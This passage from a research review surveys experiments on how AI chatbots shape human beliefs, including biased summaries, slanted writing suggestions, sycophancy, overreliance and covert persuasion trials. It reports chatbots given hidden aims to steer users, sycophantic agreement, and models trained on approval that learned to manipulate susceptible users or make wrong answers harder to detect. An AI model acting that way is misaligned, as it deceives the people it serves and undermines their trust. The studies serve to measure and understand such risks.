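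The comparison shows that people's opinions can depend slightly on which of two accurate accounts they read. Shu and colleagues attribute the difference to latent bias, a slant that a model picks up during training. But the comparison doesn't establish which text was slanted, since Wikipedia's entries might have leaned the other way.

Summaries with a deliberate liberal slant shifted the views of liberals, moderates and conservatives, while those with a conservative slant mainly shifted the views of conservatives. Karell had thought the experiment might well find nothing, and he doubts that a summary of a famous event such as the September 11 attacks would have had any effect. He also suggests, in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, that the effects could compound for people who often ask chatbots for facts. This is possible, but each participant read only two summaries, and the slants of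 many answers on different subjects might partly cancel out.

Participants saw only one version of each event and had little reason to suspect a slant, so most of them probably missed it. However, the difference in their opinions is not evidence that they missed the slant.

### Suggestions while writing

In a 2023 experiment, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others used an AI writing assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The assistant was based on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and had instructions to favour one side. People who used it were about twice as likely to argue for that side as people who wrote alone.

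Some participants may have accepted the suggestions just to finish sooner. But when participants later answered a survey about social media, their own opinions also leaned towards the assistant's side, though much less than their writing had. Psychologists have long known that writing in favour of a position can make the writer more sympathetic to it, and an assistant can start this process by suggesting part of a sentence, without telling the writer what to think.

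Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others later found similar shifts in two preregistered experiments with more than 2,500 people, on topics including the death penalty and fracking. Most participants didn't notice that the suggestions were biased or think that the assistant had influenced them. There is better evidence here than for the history summaries that people didn't notice the influence, because the researchers asked them directly. Some people may have suspected it and been unwilling to admit it, but that would not explain why so many also thought the suggestions were balanced.

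Warning people about the bias before they wrote, or telling them about it afterwards, made no clear difference. Warnings have worked better against false memories, perhaps because a warned witness can search their memory for the original event. Writers have no record of what they would have written alone, so they can't easily tell how much to correct for.

### Chatbots with a hidden aim

In these writing experiments, the assistant's bias was fixed in advance and unrelated to what the user wanted. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Jocelyn Shen and colleagues studied chatbots that steered people while giving personal advice. Their 1,035 participants in the United States and Britain each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges.

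In four of the six versions of the experiment, the model had a hidden aim and instructions to use tactics such as flattery or claims about what everyone else was doing. The aim was benign in two of these versions and harmful in the other two, where it was, for example, to sell the user something or make them depend on the chatbot. Participants rated a related statement before and after the conversation. For a question about mental health apps, the statement was that paid tools are generally more effective than free practices.

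Ratings changed by an average of 15.7 points out of 100. This average counts a fall of 10 points the same as a rise of 10, so it includes ordinary drift in people's answers. It also includes people whose chatbot had no hidden aim. It is therefore not directly comparable with the 9-point effect of open argument by GPT-4o in the British policy study. The paper's other statistics imply an average change of only about 3 points when rises and falls can cancel, although the effects of harmful and benign aims can also cancel in that figure.

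The direction of the changes is better evidence of steering. The odds that a participant moved towards the harmful belief were twice as high when the chatbot had a harmful aim. Doubling the odds less than doubles the probability, so if 30% of people would move that way when the chatbot had no harmful aim, about 46% would when it had one.

Shen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sahand Sabour and others, in which chatbots with hidden aims moved people towards harmful choices about money and emotional problems. Chatbots given only a hidden aim were nearly as effective as those that also used psychological tactics. A chatbot designed to sell a particular investment may therefore be able to do so by recommending it, without flattering the user.

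This would make hidden influence hard to detect from the wording of a conversation. Shen and colleagues ran several automated tests for manipulative or persuasive language on their conversations. Only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated reliably with how far people's beliefs moved, and the correlation was weak (0.14). The tests may work somewhat better than this suggests, because much of the movement was probably drift unrelated to the chatbot.

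Shen and colleagues told participants about the hidden aim only after the experiment, but some may have guessed earlier that the chatbot was pushing them towards something. Research on advertising gives more direct evidence about what people notice. AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) describes a chatbot built to work advertisements into its answers. When Brian Jay Tang and colleagues tested such a chatbot with 179 people, many had trouble spotting the advertisements unless they were labelled.

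Participants in Shen's experiment filled in a long questionnaire so that some of the chatbots could tailor their advice. A commercial chatbot might not need a questionnaire. AIhub points out that someone who asks for quick weeknight recipes could well be a working parent, and that a full chat history can reveal far more. It is unclear whether such details would make much difference, since personal information added very little to the effect of open argument in the British study.

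### Learning a machine's bias

People can also pick up a bias from an AI system that has no aim. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot first asked 50 people whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Each group appeared for half a second. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

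Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition system on these answers, and it classified 65% of new groups as more sad. Such a system learns to predict people's answers, and when they are hard to predict, it does best by leaning towards the more common one. To confirm this, they trained another version on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad". It learned to classify every group as more sad, which is the best strategy when the answers have no other pattern.

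Next, 50 new participants judged groups of faces without the AI and showed no overall bias, answering "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged another 300 groups. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change theirs. They changed their answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed with them.

More importantly, participants came to show the AI's bias even in the answers they gave before seeing its judgment of the same faces. The share of these answers that were "more sad" rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last, about three quarters of the way from participants' original rate to the AI's.

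Participants who saw answers from other people did not become more biased. This was partly because people who had learned from the original answers were only about as biased as those answers, while the AI had amplified the bias. The label also had an effect, since the AI's answers increased participants' bias less when the researchers presented them as a person's than when participants knew they came from an AI.

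Glickman and Sharot note that it can be rational for people to adopt an AI system's judgements if they think the system is better than they are. People who worked with an accurate system became more accurate. Participants in the face experiment saw each group of faces for only half a second and had little other evidence, so the result may apply less to beliefs that people have good reasons for.

In another experiment in the series, people saw pictures of financial managers made by Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. Most of the pictures showed white men. Afterwards, people more often picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager.

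Glickman and Sharot also checked whether people knew how much AI had influenced them. In a task about moving dots, participants thought that an accurate system had influenced them more than a biased one, although the two had influenced them about equally. This is stronger evidence than asking people whether they noticed the influence, because it compares how much influence they perceived with how much there was.

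### Chatbots that agree

In the experiments on sycophancy, the bias comes from the user. Myra Cheng and colleagues asked about 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. One version took the user's side and the other did not. Those who talked with the agreeable version came away more convinced that they were right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

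They nevertheless rated the agreeable chatbot's answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also thought it was about as objective as the other version, so presumably most of them noticed that it agreed with them but took this as a fair judgment of the quarrel.

It's unclear from this comparison how much of the difference comes from agreement. A chatbot that refuses to take someone's side might make them less sure of themselves, which would produce a difference even if the agreeable chatbot had no effect. It's also hard to say which users were misled, because the chatbot was given only one account of each quarrel and some users may have been in the right.

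Steve Rathje and colleagues studied political opinions in three experiments with more than 3,000 people. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and made them more certain of those views, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People enjoyed the sycophantic chatbot more and preferred to use it. They also tended to see it as unbiased and the challenging one as highly biased, which suggests that people judge whether a chatbot is biased mainly by whether they agree with it.

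Rathje and colleagues then separated the effect of a sycophantic chatbot's praise and validation from the effect of the facts it supplies to support the user's side. The one-sided facts made views more extreme and certain, whereas the validation made the conversation more enjoyable. A chatbot without the compliments would therefore be less pleasant but could still push people towards extremes. Supplying one-sided facts is also close to open argument, except that the user already agrees with the argument.

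Batista and Griffiths tested how one-sided examples affect people's beliefs about a question that has a correct answer. They adapted a well-known puzzle in which people see three numbers, such as 2, 4 and 6, and try to work out the rule. In the original puzzle, the rule is that the numbers increase. Someone who suspects that the numbers must go up by two can look at 10, 12, 14 and then 20, 22, 24 and grow more confident each time without learning that 1, 5, 30 also fits.

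In the experiment, 557 participants got help from AI systems that chose examples in different ways. People who got examples drawn fairly from the true rule discovered it about five times as often as people who used an ordinary chatbot. Users of the ordinary chatbot were about as overconfident, and about as unlikely to find the rule, as users of a chatbot explicitly instructed to be sycophantic. This doesn't show that the ordinary chatbot was flattering people, because it may have offered examples that fitted their guesses as a way of helping. People often test their own ideas in the same one-sided way.

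All three studies used short interactions, so they can't show whether people become steadily more certain over weeks, as the models of delusional spiraling predict. But people prefer agreeable chatbots, which makes repeated exposure more likely.

### Comparing these effects with open argument

Only some of these results can go on the same scale as the experiments on open argument. The table converts those results to points out of 100. The first three rows compare the AI's influence with a control group or a neutral alternative. The last two compare AI systems that pushed people in different directions, which makes the differences larger.

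| What the AI did | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Summarised two historical events | Wikipedia entries | 2.5 points |
| Wrote a 200-word argument on British policy | No persuasion | 6.1 points |
| Argued about British policy in conversation | No persuasion | 9 points |
| Took the user's side in a personal conflict | Did not take the user's side | about 17 points |
| Argued for a conspiracy theory | Argued against it | about 26 points |

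On these figures, open argument usually moves people further. The summaries' effect is closest in size to that of open argument in the American election experiment, where it moved support by 2 to 4 points, depending on the report; PsyPost puts it at nearly 4. But voters already knew the candidates well, while few readers knew much about the Seattle General Strike. The conflict experiment also asked people about their own behaviour, which they may judge differently from a policy or a conspiracy theory.

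The false-memory and face experiments counted errors, so their results can't go in the table. A false detail about a robbery might matter a great deal in court even if it changes nobody's opinion about anything else.

A fairer comparison would present the same content openly to some people and covertly to others. Williams-Ceci and colleagues came close by showing some participants the writing assistant's arguments as ordinary text. Those participants' attitudes moved less than those of people who saw similar arguments as suggestions while they wrote. The same content may therefore influence people more when they barely notice the influence than when they can see they are reading an argument.

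## Experiments on relying on AI answers and learning from AI

People who ask a chatbot a question may never find out whether its answer was right. In an experiment, researchers can use problems with known solutions and decide in advance which of the AI's answers will be wrong. They can also test what people can do afterwards without the AI.

### Following a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven short problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o as much as they liked. On each problem, hidden instructions made GPT-4o give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a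 short explanation either way.

People with access to the AI consulted it on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. They contrast it with "offloading", their term for using a tool while still thinking for oneself. Guingrich and colleagues would call this kind of offloading "delegation".

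The 80% figure overstates how much the AI changed people's answers, because the wrong answer was the one people were most likely to think of on their own. Accuracy is a better measure of the AI's effect.

| | Problems solved correctly |
|---|---|
| No access to AI | 45.8% |
| Access to AI that gave the right answer | 71.0% |
| Access to AI that gave the wrong answer | 31.5% |

The last two rows include problems on which people never consulted the AI. If people would otherwise have solved about 46% of the problems on which they did consult it, they lost about 27 correct solutions for every 100 consultations that produced a wrong answer. That loss is large but much smaller than 80.

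People with access also did better overall, solving about 51% of the problems even though the AI was wrong half the time. On these figures, access would raise accuracy as long as the AI was right more than about 36% of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be reasonable. More worryingly, people's confidence in their answers was 11.7 points higher with the AI (77.0 compared with 65.3), while accuracy was only about 5 points higher. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the AI were not reliably less confident.

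In a second experiment, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy but didn't clearly change how well people distinguished right AI answers from wrong ones. In a third, some participants received money for correct answers and feedback after each problem on whether they had got it right. They rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. The experiment can't separate the effects of the money and the feedback, and people who use a chatbot at home usually get neither.

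Across the three experiments, when people consulted the AI and it was wrong, they gave its answer 73% of the time. They rejected its answer and solved the problem 20% of the time, and rejected it but still got the problem wrong 7% of the time. Shaw and Nave count every case in the 73% as surrender, although some people may have checked the answer and missed the mistake. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a reasoning test were less likely to.

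Participants had to answer every problem, but outside an experiment people can say they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice makes people less willing to say this, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate.

### When reliance becomes overreliance

Whether people rely on AI too much depends partly on how overreliance is defined. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three definitions. Under one, people overrely if they accept suggestions more often than the suggestions are right. Shaw and Nave's participants clearly did, since they accepted about 86% of answers from a source that was right half the time. Under another, people overrely only if they accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones. These participants did not, since they accepted right suggestions more often.

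The most demanding definition depends on whether people who would have been right without the AI follow its wrong suggestions more often than people who would have been wrong follow its right ones. Researchers can apply it only if they know what people would have answered alone, which Shaw and Nave did not record.

All three definitions measure reliance after people accept or reject an answer. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for earlier signs in clicks and keystrokes. They asked 77 people to use a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip, and planted plausible errors in its answers. People whose work contained few of these errors tended to read the task carefully first and edit what they pasted. Those whose work contained many tended to skip the instructions,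 copy large blocks of text and keep going back to the chatbot's answers.

Some people in the second group hesitated over an error and asked the chatbot about it, but then accepted it anyway. Asking the same chatbot a follow-up question may therefore be a poor way to check an answer, even if it feels like checking. These habits were associated with errors, but the study does not show that they caused them. The study also encouraged people to rely on the chatbot, because the tasks were hard to finish in time without it and participants were told to use it.

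### Does visible reasoning help?

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Companies often show users a summary of these steps. Seeing them could help a user find a mistake, but it could also make a wrong answer more convincing.

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested what happens when people know something the AI doesn't. They asked 752 people to predict which job candidates an imaginary firm would hire. For the first 20 candidates, participants saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, they also saw a rating for personality fit, which mattered more than either of the others. The researchers told participants that the AI never had this rating. For each candidate, participants made their own prediction, saw the AI's recommendation and then made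 a final prediction.

When they had the extra rating, people who saw only the AI's recommendation agreed with it 77.3% of the time. Agreement was 81.3% among those who also saw a short version of its reasoning and 81.7% among those who saw a long one. Every group agreed with the AI less than before they got the extra rating, so people did make some allowance for the information it lacked, but they made less when they could see its reasoning. This is a problem for Lange's advice to reconsider deference when one has reasons the system did not take into account, because people may know that the system lacks those reasons and still give them too little weight.

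The extra rating raised accuracy by 18.2 points for people who saw no reasoning, 16.2 for those who saw the short version and 15.0 for those who saw the long one. Part of this difference may be because seeing the reasoning made people slightly more accurate on the first 20 candidates, which left them less room to improve.

Visible reasoning looks more useful in a study of people who couldn't work out the answer themselves. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high school graduates an AI system's answers to very hard questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. Each participant judged eight answers and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The shares of wrong answers accepted can be calculated from the paper's other figures.

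| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The full reasoning made people much more willing to accept right answers and hardly more willing to accept wrong ones. This suggests that it was somewhat informative, although Palod and colleagues describe it as persuasive but not informative. The arguments for and against did as well overall and were the only addition that clearly reduced acceptance of wrong answers. But each row comes from just 25 people, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Even the best groups were not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

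Other experiments suggest that people don't examine explanations very closely. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) used flawed reasoning and found that people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), the style of an explanation affected how often people followed an AI system's predictions but had no clear effect on how accurate people were.

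*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that visible reasoning makes an AI system look as if it thinks, but that people defer to the system only if they also believe it knows better than they do. The paper cites experiments on diagnosing skin conditions, in which explanations made laypeople more likely to follow AI advice uncritically, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice.

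### Training on human approval

Training a model on people's approval may make its wrong answers harder to spot, since people can rate a wrong answer that looks right as highly as a correct one. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this by using reinforcement learning from human feedback to train models to answer questions about long passages or write computer programs. They then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was correct.

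After the training, people approved more of the models' answers, although the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. The trained models were better at making a coherent case from selected or invented evidence, and their faulty programs were more likely to pass the simple tests that a person in a hurry would try.

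Micah Carroll and colleagues later examined the code and reported serious bugs, which they said made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence of the effect. They didn't dispute the general danger. In earlier simulations that Carroll worked on, models trained on users' approval learned to manipulate the few users who rewarded manipulation and to behave normally with the rest. So it remains plausible that training on approval can teach a model to mislead people, but Wen's figures are weak evidence of how much ordinary training does so.

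### Chatting and searching

Before chatbots, many people would have typed the same questions into a search engine, so the effect of asking a chatbot depends partly on how much they would have learned that way. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,147 people in Britain to use either a chatbot or a search engine to research two of four political topics, such as immigration or climate change. Before and afterwards, participants rated true and false statements about all four topics on a seven-point scale.

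Doing research widened the gap between people's ratings of true and false statements by about a quarter of a point. The difference between chat and search was close to zero, with a plausible range of −0.09 to 0.13 points. A difference of 0.13 points would be about half the benefit of research itself, so the trial doesn't establish that the two methods are equally good. People who used chat finished about 10% sooner.

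In a separate trial with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to support users' existing beliefs or to argue for one side. The instructions made no clear difference to what people believed. Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots made political views more extreme, but participants in that study were discussing their opinions. People may be harder to mislead when they set out to check facts.

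Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun got a less favourable result in 2025, in experiments with more than 10,000 participants. People learned about a practical subject, such as how to start a vegetable garden, from either an AI summary or ordinary web links, and then wrote advice for someone else. Those who had read an AI summary spent less time learning and felt less invested in their advice. Their advice was also shorter, contained fewer facts, and was more similar to what other people wrote. Readers who didn't know how the writers had learned found this advice less helpful.

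The difference remained when both groups had access to the same facts. Melumad and Yun think people learn more deeply when they have to choose and combine sources themselves.

These results are compatible with those of Luettgau and colleagues. A chatbot may be as good as a search engine at helping people recognise true statements, but worse at helping them explain a subject. For example, a person can recognise that a statement about immigration is true without being able to explain immigration policy to a friend. Neither group showed how much people remembered months later.

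### Tutors that give answers and tutors that give hints

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a trial with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. After a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised maths problems and then took an exam without any help. One group practised with only their notes and textbooks. A second group also had a chatbot based on GPT-4 that worked much like ChatGPT. A third group had their notes, textbooks and a tutor based on the same model, instructed to give hints rather than the full answer.

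| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% higher | about the same |

The percentages compare each group with the students who had no AI. Many students with the ordinary chatbot simply asked it for the answer. They did worse on the exam but didn't think they had learned less. A school that looked only at their practice scores, or asked them how much they were learning, would have concluded that the chatbot was helping.

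The tutor that gave hints prevented this loss, but it didn't improve exam results. The large improvement students made in practice with it disappeared when they worked alone. The trial can't show that the hints made the difference, because this tutor also had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes. The ordinary chatbot had neither, and its answers were wrong about half the time.

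Gregory Kestin and colleagues found that students in a Harvard physics course learned more from an AI tutor than from a class built around group problem-solving. The 194 students learned one topic at home with the tutor and another in class, with the order reversed for half of them. The median test score was 2.75 before the lessons, 3.5 after the class and 4.5 after the AI tutor, so the gain was more than twice as large with the tutor. Most students also spent less time with the tutor than the class took.

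As in Turkey, the tutor had correct solutions to work from, and it guided students one step at a time. But it taught them new material, whereas the Turkish students used AI only to practice what their teacher had just reviewed. Harvard students may also be unusually good at learning on their own. Kestin and colleagues tested them soon after each lesson, so the trial doesn't show how long the advantage lasted.

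### Four weeks of help with false news

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people who get help spotting false news learn to do it themselves. Sixty-seven people took part in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged whether four news items, each with a headline and an image, were real or fake. They discussed the items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, judged them again, and then judged new items without help.

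The discussions raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. But accuracy on the new items at the end of each session fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the last, almost entirely because people missed more of the fakes. Rani and colleagues suggest that using AI may eventually damage people's ability to detect misinformation.

The judgements that people made at the start of each session, before they talked to the chatbot, don't clearly support this. If people had lost a skill, their accuracy should have fallen here too. It was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, but the true change could plausibly have been anything from a 15-point fall to a 2-point rise. The larger fall at the end of the sessions might reflect tiredness, or a habit of waiting for the AI's verdict that wears off between sessions. It's hard to tell without a group that judged the same items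 and never used AI. There is better evidence that people did not improve, despite many conversations about how to tell real news from fake.

People whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes at the start of sessions, while those whose chatbot gave away the answer immediately tended to be worse. During the discussions, guiding questions were associated with slightly lower accuracy, if anything. This fits the idea that making people work harder lowers their accuracy at first but helps them later. But Rani and colleagues compared many features of the conversations and didn't assign them at random, so some of these links may be accidental.

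### Telling learning from leaning

People can do better with an AI system because they have learned something or because they are relying on it. To tell which, researchers have to test them without the AI on new problems, since they might only remember the answers to old ones. Researchers also need a delayed test and a comparison group that spends the same time learning in another way.

| Study | Test without AI | Comparison group | When |
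|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Rating statements they had rated before | Internet search | Straight afterwards |
| Melumad and Yun | Writing advice | Web links | Straight afterwards |
| Bastani and colleagues | Maths exam | Notes and textbooks | Straight afterwards |
| Kestin and colleagues | Physics test | Class with group work | Soon afterwards |
| Rani and colleagues | Judging new news items | None | Straight afterwards and two weeks later |

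None of these studies has every feature. The study with the longest delay has no comparison group, and the studies with the best comparisons tested people almost immediately.

Relying on an AI's answer can be reasonable. Someone who wants to know whether two drugs are safe together may never need to answer the question alone, so a reliable source may be enough. A pharmacy student, however, will have to notice when the source is wrong.

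### Teaching grandmasters what a machine knows

The students in these trials were learning things that human teachers already knew, but Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to teach people something that perhaps no human knew. They used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had learned chess by playing against itself and had become far stronger than any person.

AlphaZero represents each chess position as a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues looked for directions in this space that separated the plans AlphaZero chose from the plans it rejected, and treated each direction as a candidate concept. To check that a concept could be taught, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of it and tested whether that version then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. They also kept only concepts that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

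Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions or among the world's top players, then solved chess puzzles based on these concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles of the same kind, without explanation in words, and finally solved new ones.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

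All four grandmasters improved, but each solved so few puzzles that the smallest gain may amount to a single puzzle. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on ordinary puzzles, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the task. Because the correct answer was always AlphaZero's own move, the grandmasters might have learned to predict its style without fully grasping the idea behind it. But they found the right move in positions they hadn't seen before, which they couldn't have done by memorising solutions, so their improvement is closer to conceptual change than to learning a fact.

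In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Minkyu Shin and colleagues later used a superhuman Go program to rate 5.8 million moves that professionals had played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of their moves had changed little for decades, but it rose soon after AlphaGo's victory. Players also made more moves that nobody had recorded before in the same situation, and these new moves tended to be good.

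Players can memorise a program's opening moves, which would explain some of the improvement. But an opponent can leave the memorised sequence at any point, and then the player has to understand the position. The study relies on the timing of the change because there is no comparison group of professionals who hadn't heard of AlphaGo. A sudden improvement after decades of little change would be quite a coincidence if the programs had no effect.

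Games are an especially favourable case for learning from a more capable system. Players can test a strange move from AlphaZero by trying it and seeing who wins, instead of trusting that it is good. A professional can do this thousands of times against opponents who will punish a bad idea, and can use a program to see what would have happened after a different move. Players can also agree that the program is better, because it beats them.

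Few of the subjects people discuss with chatbots give such clear feedback. Programming comes fairly close, since a programmer can run the code, though some faults appear only months later. If a chatbot teaches someone a new way to think about inflation, she can't test it by playing a game, and economists may disagree about whether it is an improvement.

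## Field experiments and records of ordinary use

Outside an experiment, people choose what to ask a chatbot, and they may never ask about tax policy or the moon landings. So the effect of chatbots on beliefs in ordinary life depends first on what people ask them.

### How many people ask

Between 8% and 40% of American adults have used AI for election information, depending on how the survey question is worded, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) on CITP Blog, from a technology policy centre at Princeton University. The lower figure comes from Pew Research and the higher one from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. Both figures may leave out people who only read the AI summaries in search results, which 65% of Americans say they see at least sometimes. In Britain, Luettgau and colleagues found that 13% of eligible voters had asked a chatbot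 for political information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 general election.

In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of 48 countries and territories, 7% of people said they used chatbots for news every week, as did 15% of those under 25. In a 2024 survey by KFF, an American health policy organisation, about one adult in six said they asked a chatbot for health information or advice at least once a month. These figures are probably too low by now. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about health.

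Someone who answers yes in such a survey may have asked an AI one question or hundreds, so the surveys can't show how much of what people hear about a subject comes from AI.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that took sides

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which users chose what to discuss. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group had a custom-built chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy, but only when the topic came up naturally. The second had an ordinary chatbot. The third had the ordinary chatbot and then a single conversation in which an AI system openly tried to change their minds.

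| | Shift in attitude | Equivalent on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

The covert chatbot's effect may not be real. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and two groups of that size could easily differ by 0.08 standard deviations by chance. Adjusting for people's starting views would reduce this uncertainty. But even without it, the experiment was large enough to show that the covert chatbot had a far smaller effect than the open conversation.

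The topic may rarely have come up. The abstract doesn't give a frequency, but if covert arguments worked as well as open ones and roughly one participant in ten had ever encountered one, the effect would be about 0.034. That rate seems quite possible for a single economic policy. People also tend to steer conversations toward their own affairs. In *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026), Americans who had up to five minutes to discuss inflation with an AI assistant mostly asked about their household budgets.

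Covert argument may also be weaker than open argument. Hackenburg and colleagues traced most of AI's advantage over human persuaders to the quantity of information it supplied, and a chatbot that has to hide its purpose has less room for that. It can't fill the screen with reasons to oppose a tariff when the user has asked about the price of a washing machine. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models persuaded people when instructed to argue for a side, but had no detectable effect when they gave information in their usual way. Kalla's chatbot was somewhere between the two. Covert influence isn't always weak, though, since the biased writing assistants changed people's attitudes more than the same kind of arguments did as ordinary text.

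The third possible explanation is that people noticed the argument and resisted it. They can't have been very attached to their views on the policy, because one open conversation moved similar people a long way, but they might have disliked getting a political argument they hadn't asked for. This explanation has the least support of the three. The most likely one seems to be that people had little exposure to the argument.

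Chat records could help settle the question. Among people who raised the policy, researchers could compare how far views changed in the covert group and in the ordinary chatbot group. The two chatbots should have behaved alike until a person first raised the policy, so this comparison would be fairer than one between people who raised it and people who didn't.

Timing may also explain some of the gap. The open conversation came at the end, so its effect may have been fresh when people gave their final ratings, while the effect of an argument from the second week had six weeks to fade. In the British and American studies of open argument, more than half of the effect was gone after a month.

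Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the threat to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This is reasonable for a company or government that wants to move the public on one policy. It applies less to subjects that people often raise, such as their health or their marriage, where a biased chatbot would have many more chances to influence them. The chatbot in the study also responded only when its topic came up, whereas another could steer the conversation towards it. The eight-week study also can't show what happens over several years, or what effect a chatbot has when it supports people's existing views instead of opposing them.

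Talking to an AI can also change how people act on their beliefs, which a study that measures only beliefs can miss. In Gorodnichenko and Heil's trial of about 4,000 people, the conversation left people's understanding of economics and their explanations of inflation largely unchanged. But the AI generally advised them to spend less, and this changed how their expectations about inflation affected both their planned and actual spending.

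### Where is the persuasion?

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's persuasive power in experiments has not appeared in politics, and uses the American midterm elections of November 2026 as the main example. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. More than 90% of this money supported Republicans, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), and many of their candidates lost. Polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points, the opposite of what should have happened if the advertisements had produced a late swing toward Republicans.

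However, the advertisements are poor evidence about conversational AI, because they were videos, often of absurd scenes such as a Trojan horse full of socialists, while the experiments tested conversations full of facts. The election result can't show their effect either, since Republicans might have lost by more without them. Polls are wrong for many reasons, and a small effect could easily go undetected within a four-point error.

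Tadepalli's evidence on text messages is more relevant, because some campaigns used chatbots to hold conversations with voters. One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is about two or three of every thousand voters targeted. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports similar numbers from Vector Political, a Democratic firm that sent over 3 million texts and had more than 35,000 conversations. The firm's partner was pleased with how many people engaged, but even if one conversation in ten had changed a vote, that would be about 3,500 votes spread over all the races the firm worked on.

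Tadepalli thinks experiments make persuasion unusually easy because participants have agreed to pay attention. Simon made a similar argument two months earlier. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) account for this in their estimates in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They treat persuasion as two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Most experiments measure only the second step. If a conversation persuades 10% of the people who have it, but only 1% of voters have it, then it persuades one voter in a thousand.

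Foreign influence campaigns also seem to fail at the first step, reaching an audience. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on such campaigns, from 2024, in which none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* describes a similar pattern in 2026, when three China-linked groups of accounts drew most of their attention from within their own circles.

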